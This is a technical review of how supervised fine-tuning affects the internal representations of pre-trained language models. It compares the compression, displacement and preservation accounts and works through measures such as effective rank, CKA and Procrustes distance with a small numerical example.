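# Does supervised fine-tuning compress, displace or preserve the representations of a pre-trained language model?

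## Three accounts of what fine-tuning does to a pre-trained model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training of a language model on example prompts paired with the responses its developers want. It turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions or does a single job such as grading essays. Pre-training on a large body of text has already given the model internal features for grammar, facts, arithmetic and much else, and researchers disagree about what SFT does to them. Some hold that it squeezes the features into fewer dimensions (compression). Others think new features overwrite them (displacement), or that they survive nearly intact and the model just uses them differently (preservation). Which account is right affects, for instance, whether a skill that vanished after fine-tuning can be recovered with little further training.

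### Hidden states, SFT and LoRA

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time. Each part computes a correction and adds it to the vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. In GPT-2, the MLP takes the stream as input after attention has added to it, while in the Pythia models both parts take the same input and the layer adds their outputs together (Billa, 2026, *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*).

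A hidden state is the value of this stream for one token after a given layer. In a model that reads from left to right, it depends only on that token and the text before it, which *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes precise. After the last layer, an output matrix with one row per vocabulary item converts the hidden state into a probability for every next token.

A feature is a property of the text that the hidden states encode, such as "this noun is plural" or "this passage is in French". Researchers usually work on the assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in the vector space, and that there are more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap. To test whether a feature is present, they train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the hidden states. If a linear probe succeeds, the feature is linearly readable.

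Pre-training adjusts all the weights so that the model predicts the next token in a huge corpus, and the result is the base model. SFT keeps the same kind of loss but applies it to the response tokens of a much smaller dataset. In the notation of *Forgetting* (2025) and of Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, it minimises, up to averaging,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_j \log p_\theta(y_{i,j} \mid x_i, y_{i,<j})$$

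where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token of its response and $\theta$ stands for the weights. No term in this loss refers to the features of the base model. Whatever happens to them is a side effect of lowering the loss on the new examples, which is why the matter needs measurement at all.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. A popular alternative, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices, so that $W = W_0 + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, the parameter count in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) is 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million for full fine-tuning. More training usually follows SFT. In the common two-stage pipeline that *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) describes, the second stage is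 reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training raises the probability of those that score well.

### Compression

The argument for compression is older than chat models. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, started from the observation that the input to a classifier holds far more than the label requires. A photograph has a great many pixels and its label may be one word. The best representation, on their argument, keeps whatever helps to predict the label and drops the rest. Formally it minimises

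$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

where $X$ is the input, $Z$ the representation, $Y$ the label, and $I$ the mutual information, meaning how much one variable reveals about another. The number $\beta$ sets how much a bit of prediction is worth against a bit of storage. They concluded that hidden layers must compress their input if a network trained on limited data is to generalise.

Applied to SFT, the argument is that pre-training rewards features that help with any text, whereas fine-tuning on school mathematics rewards only a few of them and makes the rest unnecessary. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) set out to test the hypothesis that SFT forces a model to compress its general features to make room for the demands of the task. If the hypothesis is right, the hidden states of the fine-tuned model should have a lower effective rank, which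 is roughly the number of directions in use.

The bottleneck theory is disputed. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) recounts two objections: Saxe and colleagues showed that the compression seen in small networks can depend on which non-linearity the network uses, and Goldfeld and colleagues showed that networks can generalise without compressing. SFT raises a further difficulty because its targets are responses rather than labels. A response may run to hundreds of words and depend on almost any detail of the prompt, so a model that answers open questions can safely discard little information. The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest for narrow tasks with short answers and weakest for broad instruction tuning.

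A more basic problem is that the claim that the model discards information about its input is false if read literally. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely lead to different final hidden states, and that this stays true after any finite number of gradient-descent steps. Because the hidden state is an analytic function of the weights, the weight settings that give two different prompts the same hidden state have zero volume. If the initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, gradient descent has zero probability of moving them into that set. Billions of comparisons on six language models also found no two prompts with the same hidden state.

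So "discarding" a feature can only mean making it harder to read. A feature whose variance has shrunk to a millionth of its neighbours' can still be recovered mathematically, but it is probably useless to the next layer. The version of compression worth testing is therefore the geometric one, in which the model keeps the same information but holds it in fewer directions or spreads it less evenly across them.

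Conklin and colleagues offer some evidence on when such compression happens. They sorted hidden states into soft bins by angle, which gives a coarse estimate of information that can fall even when no two prompts have the same hidden state. During the pre-training of OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, information about the input first grew and then slowly shrank. Post-training increased information about human preferences but hardly changed the total in the two model families they checked. This is evidence against strong compression by SFT, but it isn't decisive because they averaged over all layers, which could easily hide compression confined to the last few.

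### Displacement

Neural networks trained on new data often lose skills they had before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) traces the literature on it back to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. The standard explanation, which *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) repeats for language models, is that old and new tasks share weights, so updates for the new task overwrite what the old one needed. Displacement extends this explanation from weights to features, meaning that features readable in the hidden states before fine-tuning are no longer readable afterward.

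The classic theoretical statement comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They analysed a two-layer linear network that computes $v^\top B x$, where $B$ extracts features from the input $x$ and the "head" $v$ turns them into a prediction. With training inputs stacked as the rows of $X$ and targets in $Y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

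$$2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

If an input direction $u$ is orthogonal to all the training inputs, then $Xu = 0$, so the gradient does not affect $Bu$ and the features for that direction stay as pre-training left them. Fine-tuning does change the features along the training directions, and the head adjusts to those changes. On unfamiliar inputs, the adjusted head is applied to features that have not changed, so its predictions are wrong.

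Kumar and colleagues call this distortion, and they measured its effect on ten image datasets in which test conditions differed from training conditions. Full fine-tuning was more accurate than training only the head on data like the training data (85% versus 83%), but less accurate on data from the changed conditions (59% versus 66%).

The damage on unfamiliar inputs comes from a mismatch between features that stayed the same and a head that changed, rather than from the simple destruction of features that people cite this result to show. It also depends on the head being poor at the start. When Kumar and colleagues trained the head first and the whole network afterwards, features changed 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on unfamiliar data was 10 points higher. A language model starts SFT with the output matrix from pre-training, which is already a good head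 for predicting text, so their theory suggests milder distortion in SFT than in their image classifiers.

More recent work also supports displacement. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that SFT disrupted existing circuits in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model more than reinforcement learning did. Zhao and colleagues describe new information overwriting old features in the top layers of fine-tuned models.

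Forgetting alone is weak evidence about what fine-tuning does to representations, because a model can fail a test while still having the features it needs. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argued that a drop in performance often reflects lost "task alignment", roughly the link between a kind of question and the knowledge that answers it. In their experiments with a synthetic dataset, the first optimisation steps on a new task were enough to break that link. Kotha and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), similarly argued that fine-tuning skews the model's inference about which task it faces but leaves the capability in place. Rewording the prompt or training briefly on a few old examples can then restore the old skill.

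Forgetting can occur largely outside the layers. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) froze parts of models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and located the forgetting mainly in the output matrix, in the rows for tokens that rarely appear in the new data. Changing the optimiser for that matrix alone removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven stable configurations. But repairing the rows after training recovered less than 5%, so the hidden states may also have changed somewhat.

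### Preservation

The preservation account has the best-known name of the three, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). On this view, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and alignment teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with users. *LIMA* fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully prepared examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer them to those of a same-sized model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. So little data could hardly have taught the model to answer this well, and the ability must therefore have come from pre-training.

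Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct support. They had a fine-tuned model write answers, then checked how highly its base model ranked each token, given the question and the preceding tokens. The fine-tuned model's token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens that shifted were mostly related to style and safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". Without any fine-tuning, a base model given three worked examples and a system prompt came close to the fine-tuned versions' performance and sometimes exceeded it.

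These percentages make the hypothesis look somewhat better supported than it is. At each position, the base model is given the fine-tuned model's preceding text, and the disagreements are concentrated in the opening tokens, which determine what sort of answer follows. Without that text, a base model may repeat the question or invent further ones.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, grouped the arguments for the hypothesis by whether they rely on few training examples, few trainable parameters, or no training at all, as when a prompt is enough. They then compared all three on one scale: the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been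 pre-trained could take megabytes or gigabytes, but post-training cut this by orders of magnitude. Post-training therefore makes a large difference, even if all it does is make existing abilities easy to reach. Critics such as Raghavendra and colleagues go further, noting that scores on many tasks keep rising with more fine-tuning, which should not happen if the base model already had all the abilities it needed. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) adds that showing how much superficial methods can achieve does not establish how superficial alignment itself is.

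None of this evidence comes from inside the model, and a small update can still cause a large internal change. Suppose a feature lies along a unit vector $u$. Replacing a weight matrix $W$ with $W - uu^\top W$ is a rank-one edit, the lowest rank LoRA can use, yet it removes the feature from everything that matrix writes into the residual stream. The small amount of data or number of parameters needed for fine-tuning makes preservation plausible, but confirming it requires measurements of the hidden states.

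### Different layers, inputs and stages of training

Such measurements began in earnest with BERT, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned it separately on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding answers in a passage, and parsing grammar. They then trained probes for eight linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and semantic roles. Fine-tuning lowered no probe's score by more than 3 points, while a BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points lower than the original. This was surprising because earlier studies had found that fine-tuned models ignored syntax and relied on shortcuts such as word overlap. The probes could still recover syntax from the hidden states even where it had apparently stopped influencing the answers.

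Merchant and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with the original layer by layer, and their results suggest that no single verdict fits the whole model. The top layers changed most. The question-answering model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged sharply, whereas the parser diverged from layer 4 or 5. Hidden states for sentences from the fine-tuning domain changed much more than those for ordinary Wikipedia text, which fits Kumar and colleagues' later point that training moves features mainly along the directions its data covers. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found that fine-tuning pushed examples with different labels apart while largely preserving their overall arrangement.

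Fine-tuning could therefore preserve representations in the lower layers and displace them in the last few, or compress a model's representations of mathematics problems without changing those of French poetry. Zhao and colleagues propose that, in current models, it overwrites representations in the top layers and integrates new ones with old ones in the middle layers. The effect also depends on how long training runs. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) tracked the inference patterns that models gain and lose during SFT, and found that roughly the first 1,000 steps mostly removed noisy patterns while further training mostly added overfitted ones. Two teams that stop training at different points could therefore correctly report opposite results.

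A model's outputs alone cannot show which account is right. For example, *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* reports that fine-tuned models can solve fewer problems than their base models when each gets many attempts (140 or more in one case), because the fine-tuned models' answers have become less varied. Fine-tuning may have reduced the number of directions in the hidden states, or removed features. It could equally have left the features intact, with an output layer that now makes one style of answer more likely.

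A fall in effective rank is not enough to confirm that SFT has displaced the old features, although Zhao and colleagues treat it as confirmation. Compressing the features could lower the effective rank without losing any of them, and a model that replaced a hundred old features with a hundred new ones could keep the same effective rank. Probes can also mislead. If SFT rotates the features, moving them to new directions with their mutual geometry unchanged, a probe trained on the base model fails even though one trained on the fine-tuned model succeeds.

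The table lists each account's predictions for one layer, one set of inputs and one point in training. "Readable" means that a newly trained linear probe can decode the information.

| Measurement | Compression | Displacement | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum (how variance spreads over directions) | Steeper; effective rank falls | No fixed prediction; effective rank may fall, rise or stay put | Close to that of the base model |
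| Similarity to the base model | Falls as some directions shrink relative to others | Low | High |
| Linear readability of old features | Good for features the task uses, weaker for the rest | Lost | Intact, even for features the outputs no longer reflect |
| Recovery of old behaviour | Possible with some retraining, which must amplify weak directions | Slow, close to learning afresh | Quick, from a new prompt or a few examples |

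## What the layer-wise measurements can and cannot tell apart

In nearly all layer-wise studies of fine-tuning, researchers run a fixed set of texts through the base model, record the hidden states after one layer, and stack them as the rows of a matrix $X$, with $n$ rows for the inputs and $d$ columns for the dimensions. They repeat this with the fine-tuned model to get a second matrix $Y$. A spectral measure reduces one matrix to a single number, and a similarity measure reduces the pair to one. Each number leaves out most of the information in the matrices, so it can distinguish between some of the three accounts (compression, displacement and preservation) but not others.

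An example small enough to check by hand makes this concrete. Four inputs differ in two independent features, $a$ and $b$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The base model holds $a$ on the first axis and $b$ on the second, and leaves a third axis unused:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & -1 & 0\\ -1 & 1 & 0\\ -1 & -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose fine-tuning then does one of four things to the rows $(a, b, 0)$:

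- **Compression** shrinks $b$ to a third of its size, giving $(a, b/3, 0)$.
- **Rotation** moves $b$ to the third axis, giving $(a, 0, b)$.
- **Replacement** overwrites $b$ with the product $ab$, giving $(a, ab, 0)$.
- **Offset** adds a constant 3 on the third axis, giving $(a, b, 3)$.

Of these changes, only replacement is displacement. After any of the others, a newly trained linear probe can recover $b$ perfectly by tripling the second coordinate, using the third axis, or ignoring the constant, depending on the change. After replacement, the values of $b$ over the four inputs, $(1,-1,1,-1)$, are orthogonal to both remaining columns, $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,-1,1)$, and to any constant, so the best linear prediction of $b$ is zero for every input. The information about $b$ is still present because the four hidden states still differ, and a non-linear probe could recover $b$ by multiplying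 $a$ by $ab$.

### From a matrix to a spectrum

The Gram matrix $K = XX^\top$ holds the dot product of every pair of inputs. Here it is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 & -2\\ 0 & 2 & -2 & 0\\ 0 & -2 & 2 & 0\\ -2 & 0 & 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

so inputs that differ in one feature have dot product 0 and inputs that differ in both have $-2$.

The singular value decomposition splits $X$ itself into simpler pieces:

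$$X = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each piece is a pattern over the inputs ($u_k$), written along one direction of the hidden space ($v_k$) with a certain strength (the singular value $\sigma_k$). The patterns are mutually orthogonal unit vectors, and so are the directions. In the example the patterns are $a/2$ and $b/2$, the directions are the first two axes, and both singular values are 2. (Equal singular values leave some freedom in choosing the patterns and directions, and this is the convenient choice.)

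This decomposition matches the accounts of fine-tuning well. Compression changes $\Sigma$, whose entries become 2 and 2/3. Rotation changes $V$, and replacement changes $U$. The offset changes the average hidden state, but this change disappears if researchers first centre the matrix by subtracting each column's mean.

Since $K = U\Sigma^2U^\top$, the Gram matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_k = \sigma_k^2$ and does not depend on $V$ at all. The covariance matrix $\frac{1}{n}X^\top X$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues up to the factor $1/n$, so a paper that starts from one and a paper that starts from the other end up with the same spectrum, provided both centre. Dividing by the total gives each direction's share of the variance:

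$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The shares are $\tfrac12, \tfrac12$ in the base model and $0.9, 0.1$ after compression, where the eigenvalues are 4 and 4/9.

Four summaries of these shares are in common use. The matrix-based entropy in Zhao and colleagues' study has a free parameter $\alpha$:

$$S_\alpha(K) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2 \sum_k p_k^\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the ordinary Shannon entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which is 1 bit for the base model and 0.47 bits after compression. Effective rank turns the entropy back into a count of directions:

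$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

For the base model this is $\exp(\ln 2) = 2$. After compression it is $\exp(0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 2.303) = \exp(0.325) = 1.38$.

The participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_k \lambda_k)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

The participation ratio equals $2^{S_2}$, so it belongs to the same family but falls further when the eigenvalues are unequal. If compression changes the variance shares of two directions from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio drops from 2 to $1/(0.81+0.01) = 1.22$. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) point out in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that it lies between 1, when a single direction holds all the variance, and the ordinary rank, when all non-zero eigenvalues are equal.

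The last summary, αReQ, is the exponent of a power law, $\lambda_k \propto k^{-\alpha}$, which researchers fit to the eigenvalues ordered from largest to smallest. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the entropy. A larger value means a steeper spectrum. Two eigenvalues are far too few for a real fit, but the formula gives $\alpha = 0$ for the base model and about 3.2 after compression (from $1/9 = 2^{-\alpha}$). *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, by Li, Agrawal and colleagues, uses αReQ alongside effective rank, partly because αReQ does not depend on the hidden state's dimension.

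Two different measures are called RankMe. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), which popularised effective rank for judging image models without labels, normalises the singular values rather than their squares. For compression, its formula gives shares of 3/4 and 1/4 and an effective rank of 1.75. Li and colleagues also call their measure RankMe but compute it from eigenvalues, as Zhao and colleagues in effect do, which gives 1.38. The same change can therefore look mild in one paper and severe in another. Garrido and colleagues also advise comparing effective ranks only between runs of the same training method. In their experiments, a high rank was necessary for good performance but didn't guarantee it.

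All four summaries depend only on the normalised singular values. Rotating the hidden space, scaling all hidden states by a common factor or reordering the inputs therefore doesn't change them. Replacement doesn't change them either, although it substitutes an entirely different set of orthogonal patterns for $U$. The effective rank and the participation ratio are both still 2 after replacement.

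This supports the objection to Zhao and colleagues' use of effective rank to confirm displacement. In the example, effective rank falls when the features are compressed, even though both survive, and does not change when one of them is replaced.

### Comparing two models on the same inputs

The simplest comparison takes each input's hidden state in both models and averages the cosine of the angle between them:

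$$S_{\cos} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{x_i^\top y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}$$

Lengthening any hidden state or rotating both models' states together doesn't change the cosine between the two models' states for the same input, but rotating only one model's states does. For the base rows $(a,b,0)$ and the compressed rows $(a,b/3,0)$, every dot product is $1 + \tfrac13$ and the lengths are $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt{10/9}$, so the cosine is 0.89. Rotation gives a cosine of $1/2$ for every input. Replacement gives $(1 + a)/2$, which is 1 for two inputs and 0 for the others, and averages 0.5. The offset gives $2/(\sqrt2\,\sqrt{11}) = 0.43$.

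Mean shift is the distance between the average hidden states, $\|\mu_Y - \mu_X\|$. It cannot detect changes that preserve the average, so it is zero for compression, rotation and replacement. For the offset, it is 3. Unlike the cosine, it depends on scale, so a shift of 3 is large when typical hidden states have length 1.4 and small when they have length 300.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two Gram matrices instead of the hidden states. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, popularised it for neural networks. Its linear version, for centred matrices, is

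$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\,(u_i^X\cdot u_j^Y)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The second form is the more useful one for interpretation. CKA is the overlap between the two models' patterns over the inputs, weighted by the variance each pattern carries, and $V$ does not appear. After compression the patterns agree, so the numerator is $4\cdot4 + 4\cdot\tfrac49 = 17.8$, the denominator is $5.66 \times 4.02 = 22.8$, and CKA is 0.78. After replacement only $a$ matches, which gives $16/32 = 0.5$. Rotation and the offset leave the centred Gram matrix exactly as it was, so CKA is 1.

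CKA stays the same when either model's states are rotated, reflected, shifted or uniformly scaled. It changes when one axis is stretched relative to another, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that any measure unchanged by all invertible linear transformations gives the same score to all full-rank representations once the hidden state has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. A study that runs 1,000 prompts through a model with 4,096 dimensions meets that condition, so it can't use older measures such as canonical correlation analysis in their plain form. Kornblith and colleagues also tested the measures on ten image networks with identical architectures and different random starts. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another. Linear CKA picked the matching layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best variant of canonical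 correlation analysis.

Procrustes distance asks how close the two sets of hidden states come after the best possible rotation. Billa centres both matrices, scales each so that $\|X\|_F = \|Y\|_F = 1$, and computes

$$d = \min_{R^\top R = I}\|X - YR\|_F = \sqrt{2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. The result runs from 0 (identical up to rotation) to $\sqrt2$, and the same transformations that leave CKA unchanged leave it unchanged. Compression gives $\|X^\top Y\|_* = (4 + \tfrac43)/5.96 = 0.89$ and hence a distance of 0.46. Replacement gives $4/8 = 0.5$ and a distance of 1.

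| Change to the base model | Effective rank (centred) | CKA | Mean cosine | Procrustes distance | Mean shift | Linear probe can read $b$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Compression | 1.38 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0 | Yes |
| Rotation | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Replacement | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Offset | 2 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 | 3 | Yes |

Cosine similarity gives rotation and replacement the same score, and it gives the lowest score to the offset, arguably the least harmful of the four changes. CKA separates replacement from rotation but does not detect rotation itself, which can be harmful. If a later layer's weights still read $b$ from the second axis, the layer receives nothing after rotation, even though a retrained readout could easily recover $b$. High CKA is therefore evidence that the old geometry remains, but not that the rest of the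 network can still use it. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) makes a similar point about neighbouring layers, where high CKA shows similar geometry but not that a layer does nothing.

Without centring, the offset gives eigenvalues of 4, 4 and 36, with shares of 1/11, 1/11 and 9/11. The effective rank drops from 2 to 1.82 although both features are unchanged. Li and colleagues assume centred features. Zhao and colleagues define effective rank directly on the pooled matrix and introduce centring only for CKA, so a change in the average hidden state can change their effective rank. This matters most in layers where the mean shift is large.

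### Low CKA without loss, and loss without low CKA

A low CKA score doesn't establish that fine-tuning has displaced the original representations, even though replacement has the lowest score in the table. Zhao and colleagues read low scores roughly as displacement, taking a value far below 1 as a sign that fine-tuning has substantially restructured the original geometry. Two more variations on the example show why restructured geometry doesn't mean that the original representations were lost.

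Suppose the base model already represents $b$ weakly, with rows $(a, b/3, 0)$, and fine-tuning swaps the scales of the two features to give $(a/3, b, 0)$. Both features remain perfectly readable, and the effective rank is 1.38 before and after, but CKA is $18/82 = 0.22$, much lower than for outright replacement. If fine-tuning instead overwrites the weak feature in the same base model, giving $(a, ab/3, 0)$, the effective rank is again unchanged and $b$ is no longer linearly readable, but CKA is $81/82 = 0.99$.

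Harvey and colleagues' analysis explains both results. For any property one might want to read from the hidden states, one can fit the best linear readout to each model under a penalty on large weights. Linear CKA is the average agreement between the two models' readouts, normalised to lie between 0 and 1, over random targets whose values for different inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. Under this penalty, a feature at a third of its old size gives a readout only a ninth as strong. So CKA falls when a feature shrinks, even if a probe free to use larger weights would read it without error. Because CKA is an average, it is also a poor guide to any single feature. Harvey and colleagues note that the best and worst cases over all targets are as easy to compute as the average. Reporting them looks like a sensible addition for anyone worried about forgetting, though a worst case over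 every conceivable target may be too pessimistic to be useful.

They also show that Procrustes distance is the stricter measure. A small distance guarantees that the two models' readouts are close on average, but the converse holds only when the participation ratio is low.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness in a real language model. They deleted directions from BERT's last layer, smallest variance first, and measured how well a linear probe could still classify the sentiment of film reviews. They counted a difference as noticeable if it exceeded the distance between BERT models pre-trained from different random seeds. CKA distance did not exceed this threshold until 97% of the directions were gone, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance exceeded it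 at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%. A weighted form of canonical correlation analysis exceeded it at 55%, but it also gave lower similarity to the same layer in two seeds than to distant layers of one model.

The low-variance directions matter for current models too. Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions of the hidden states and tested the models on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 22.5% for Pythia-1B and from 97.0% to 15.5% for OLMo-2-7B. Removing the strongest directions instead made little difference. CKA therefore gives most of its weight to the directions that apparently mattered least to these models' accuracy, at least on this task.

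### How many inputs, and which tokens

A centred matrix with $n$ rows has rank at most $n-1$, however many dimensions the model has. Effective rank cannot exceed this limit, and the estimate is too low even when it is well below the limit. Li and colleagues say their spectral measures need about 10,000 samples, and they used 15,000 text sequences. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images. Zhao and colleagues computed their pooled measures on 1,000 inputs per dataset. A sample of 1,000 is probably enough to show whether effective rank rises or falls when the spectrum is steep, because the same limit applies to both models. It is less reliable for measuring the size of the change, especially if fine-tuning spreads variance over many weak directions.

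Small samples, by contrast, can inflate CKA. If two sets of $n$ independent random vectors are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, and $d$ is much larger than $n$, the vectors in each set are nearly orthogonal. Both Gram matrices are then close to a multiple of the identity, which makes them similar. The expected CKA is roughly $d/(d+n)$. With 4,096 dimensions and 290 inputs, the number in Billa's probe set, that is 0.93 for unrelated representations. Real hidden states are far less evenly spread, so the participation ratio replaces $d$ in this estimate. The inflation is then usually much smaller, but still worth checking before interpreting a CKA of 0.9.

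Studies also differ in what a row is. There are three common choices:

- **All tokens of one text.** The matrix has a row per token, and its entropy describes how varied the hidden states are within that text. Zhao and colleagues call this prompt entropy and average it over 100 texts.
- **The mean over tokens.** Each text contributes one averaged vector, so the matrix describes how texts differ from one another. Billa uses this, as do Zhao and colleagues for effective rank and CKA.
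- **The last token only.** Li and colleagues choose this because the last token's state has access to the whole context and directly determines the next-token prediction.

These can give different results without any of them being wrong. If the four rows of the example were four tokens of a single text, their mean would be $(0,0,0)$, and a mean-pooled matrix would contain neither feature. Averaging keeps what is constant across a text, such as its language or topic, and cancels what alternates from word to word. The last token has a different bias because, at the end of a prompt, the model must start its response from that position, so one would expect fine-tuning on responses to have a large effect there. A last-token study and a mean-pooled study of the same pair of models could therefore report different amounts of change, or even opposite changes in effective rank.

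### When a few directions dominate

In many language models, the hidden state of the first token, a special beginning marker, becomes extremely large. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured the length of this vector in six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. They found that it grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically in the first few layers, and that the entropy of the all-token matrix collapses in the same layers. Earlier work had explained the collapse as an information bottleneck.

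Their explanation is more mundane. If the marker's hidden state has squared length $M$ and the other tokens' squared lengths add up to $R$, the largest singular value satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens line up with the marker. Once $M$ is 99 times $R$, one direction holds at least 99% of the total and the entropy has to be low, whatever the other tokens are doing. Adding a fifth row $(0,0,100)$ to the example cuts its effective rank from 2 to 1.01, with or without centring, and leaves $a$ and $b$ untouched.

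Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then tested this by removing only the first layer's MLP update to the marker token in Llama 3 8B. The normalised entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 in layers where it usually drops to 0.02. Some other models build up the large state in several stages, and there the team had to remove every stage to prevent the collapse.

This is a serious problem for all-token matrices because, unless the analysis drops the marker, a small change in the length of one token's hidden state could lower prompt entropy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a fall after SFT means the model is filtering out redundant detail, but this change could also produce it. Mean pooling dilutes the marker but may not remove it. A state 1,000 times longer than a typical one adds 10 typical lengths to the mean of a 100-token text and 5 to the mean of a 200-token text. The strongest direction in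 the pooled matrix would then mostly track text length, and two models could match almost perfectly on that while differing in much else.

Even without such outliers, hidden states tend to lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the cosine between random pairs of hidden states from models including BLOOM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3. The average was between 0.86 and 0.99 in the representative models they list. A cosine of 0.95 between the hidden states of a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same input may therefore be no higher than the cosine for two unrelated inputs. In the example, replacing $b$ with $ab$ gave an average cosine of 0.5, but it gives 0.91 if both models have the constant 3 on their third axis. Centring both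 models' hidden states first, or also reporting the cosine for random pairs, largely addresses this problem.

A high average cosine similarity between representations does not imply that a few principal components hold most of the variance. In Qwen3-8B, at the layer Holmström and colleagues examined, the average cosine was 0.99 and two components held 98% of the variance. OPT-6.7B had the same average cosine but needed 3,477 components. A large offset shared by all the representations is enough to produce such a high cosine, but principal component analysis subtracts that offset before computing the components.

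Holmström and colleagues compared languages within a model, not a base model with its fine-tuned version, but their results suggest caution in using CKA for either comparison. Across 21 models, CKA between languages stayed in a narrow range, from 0.58 to 0.73, and showed no association with how well skills learned in English transferred to other languages. A measure based on nearest neighbours had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer. They traced the difference between the two measures to information about a text's language, which had largely moved from the dominant directions to weaker ones, to which CKA gives little weight.

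### Moving CKA without changing the model's behaviour

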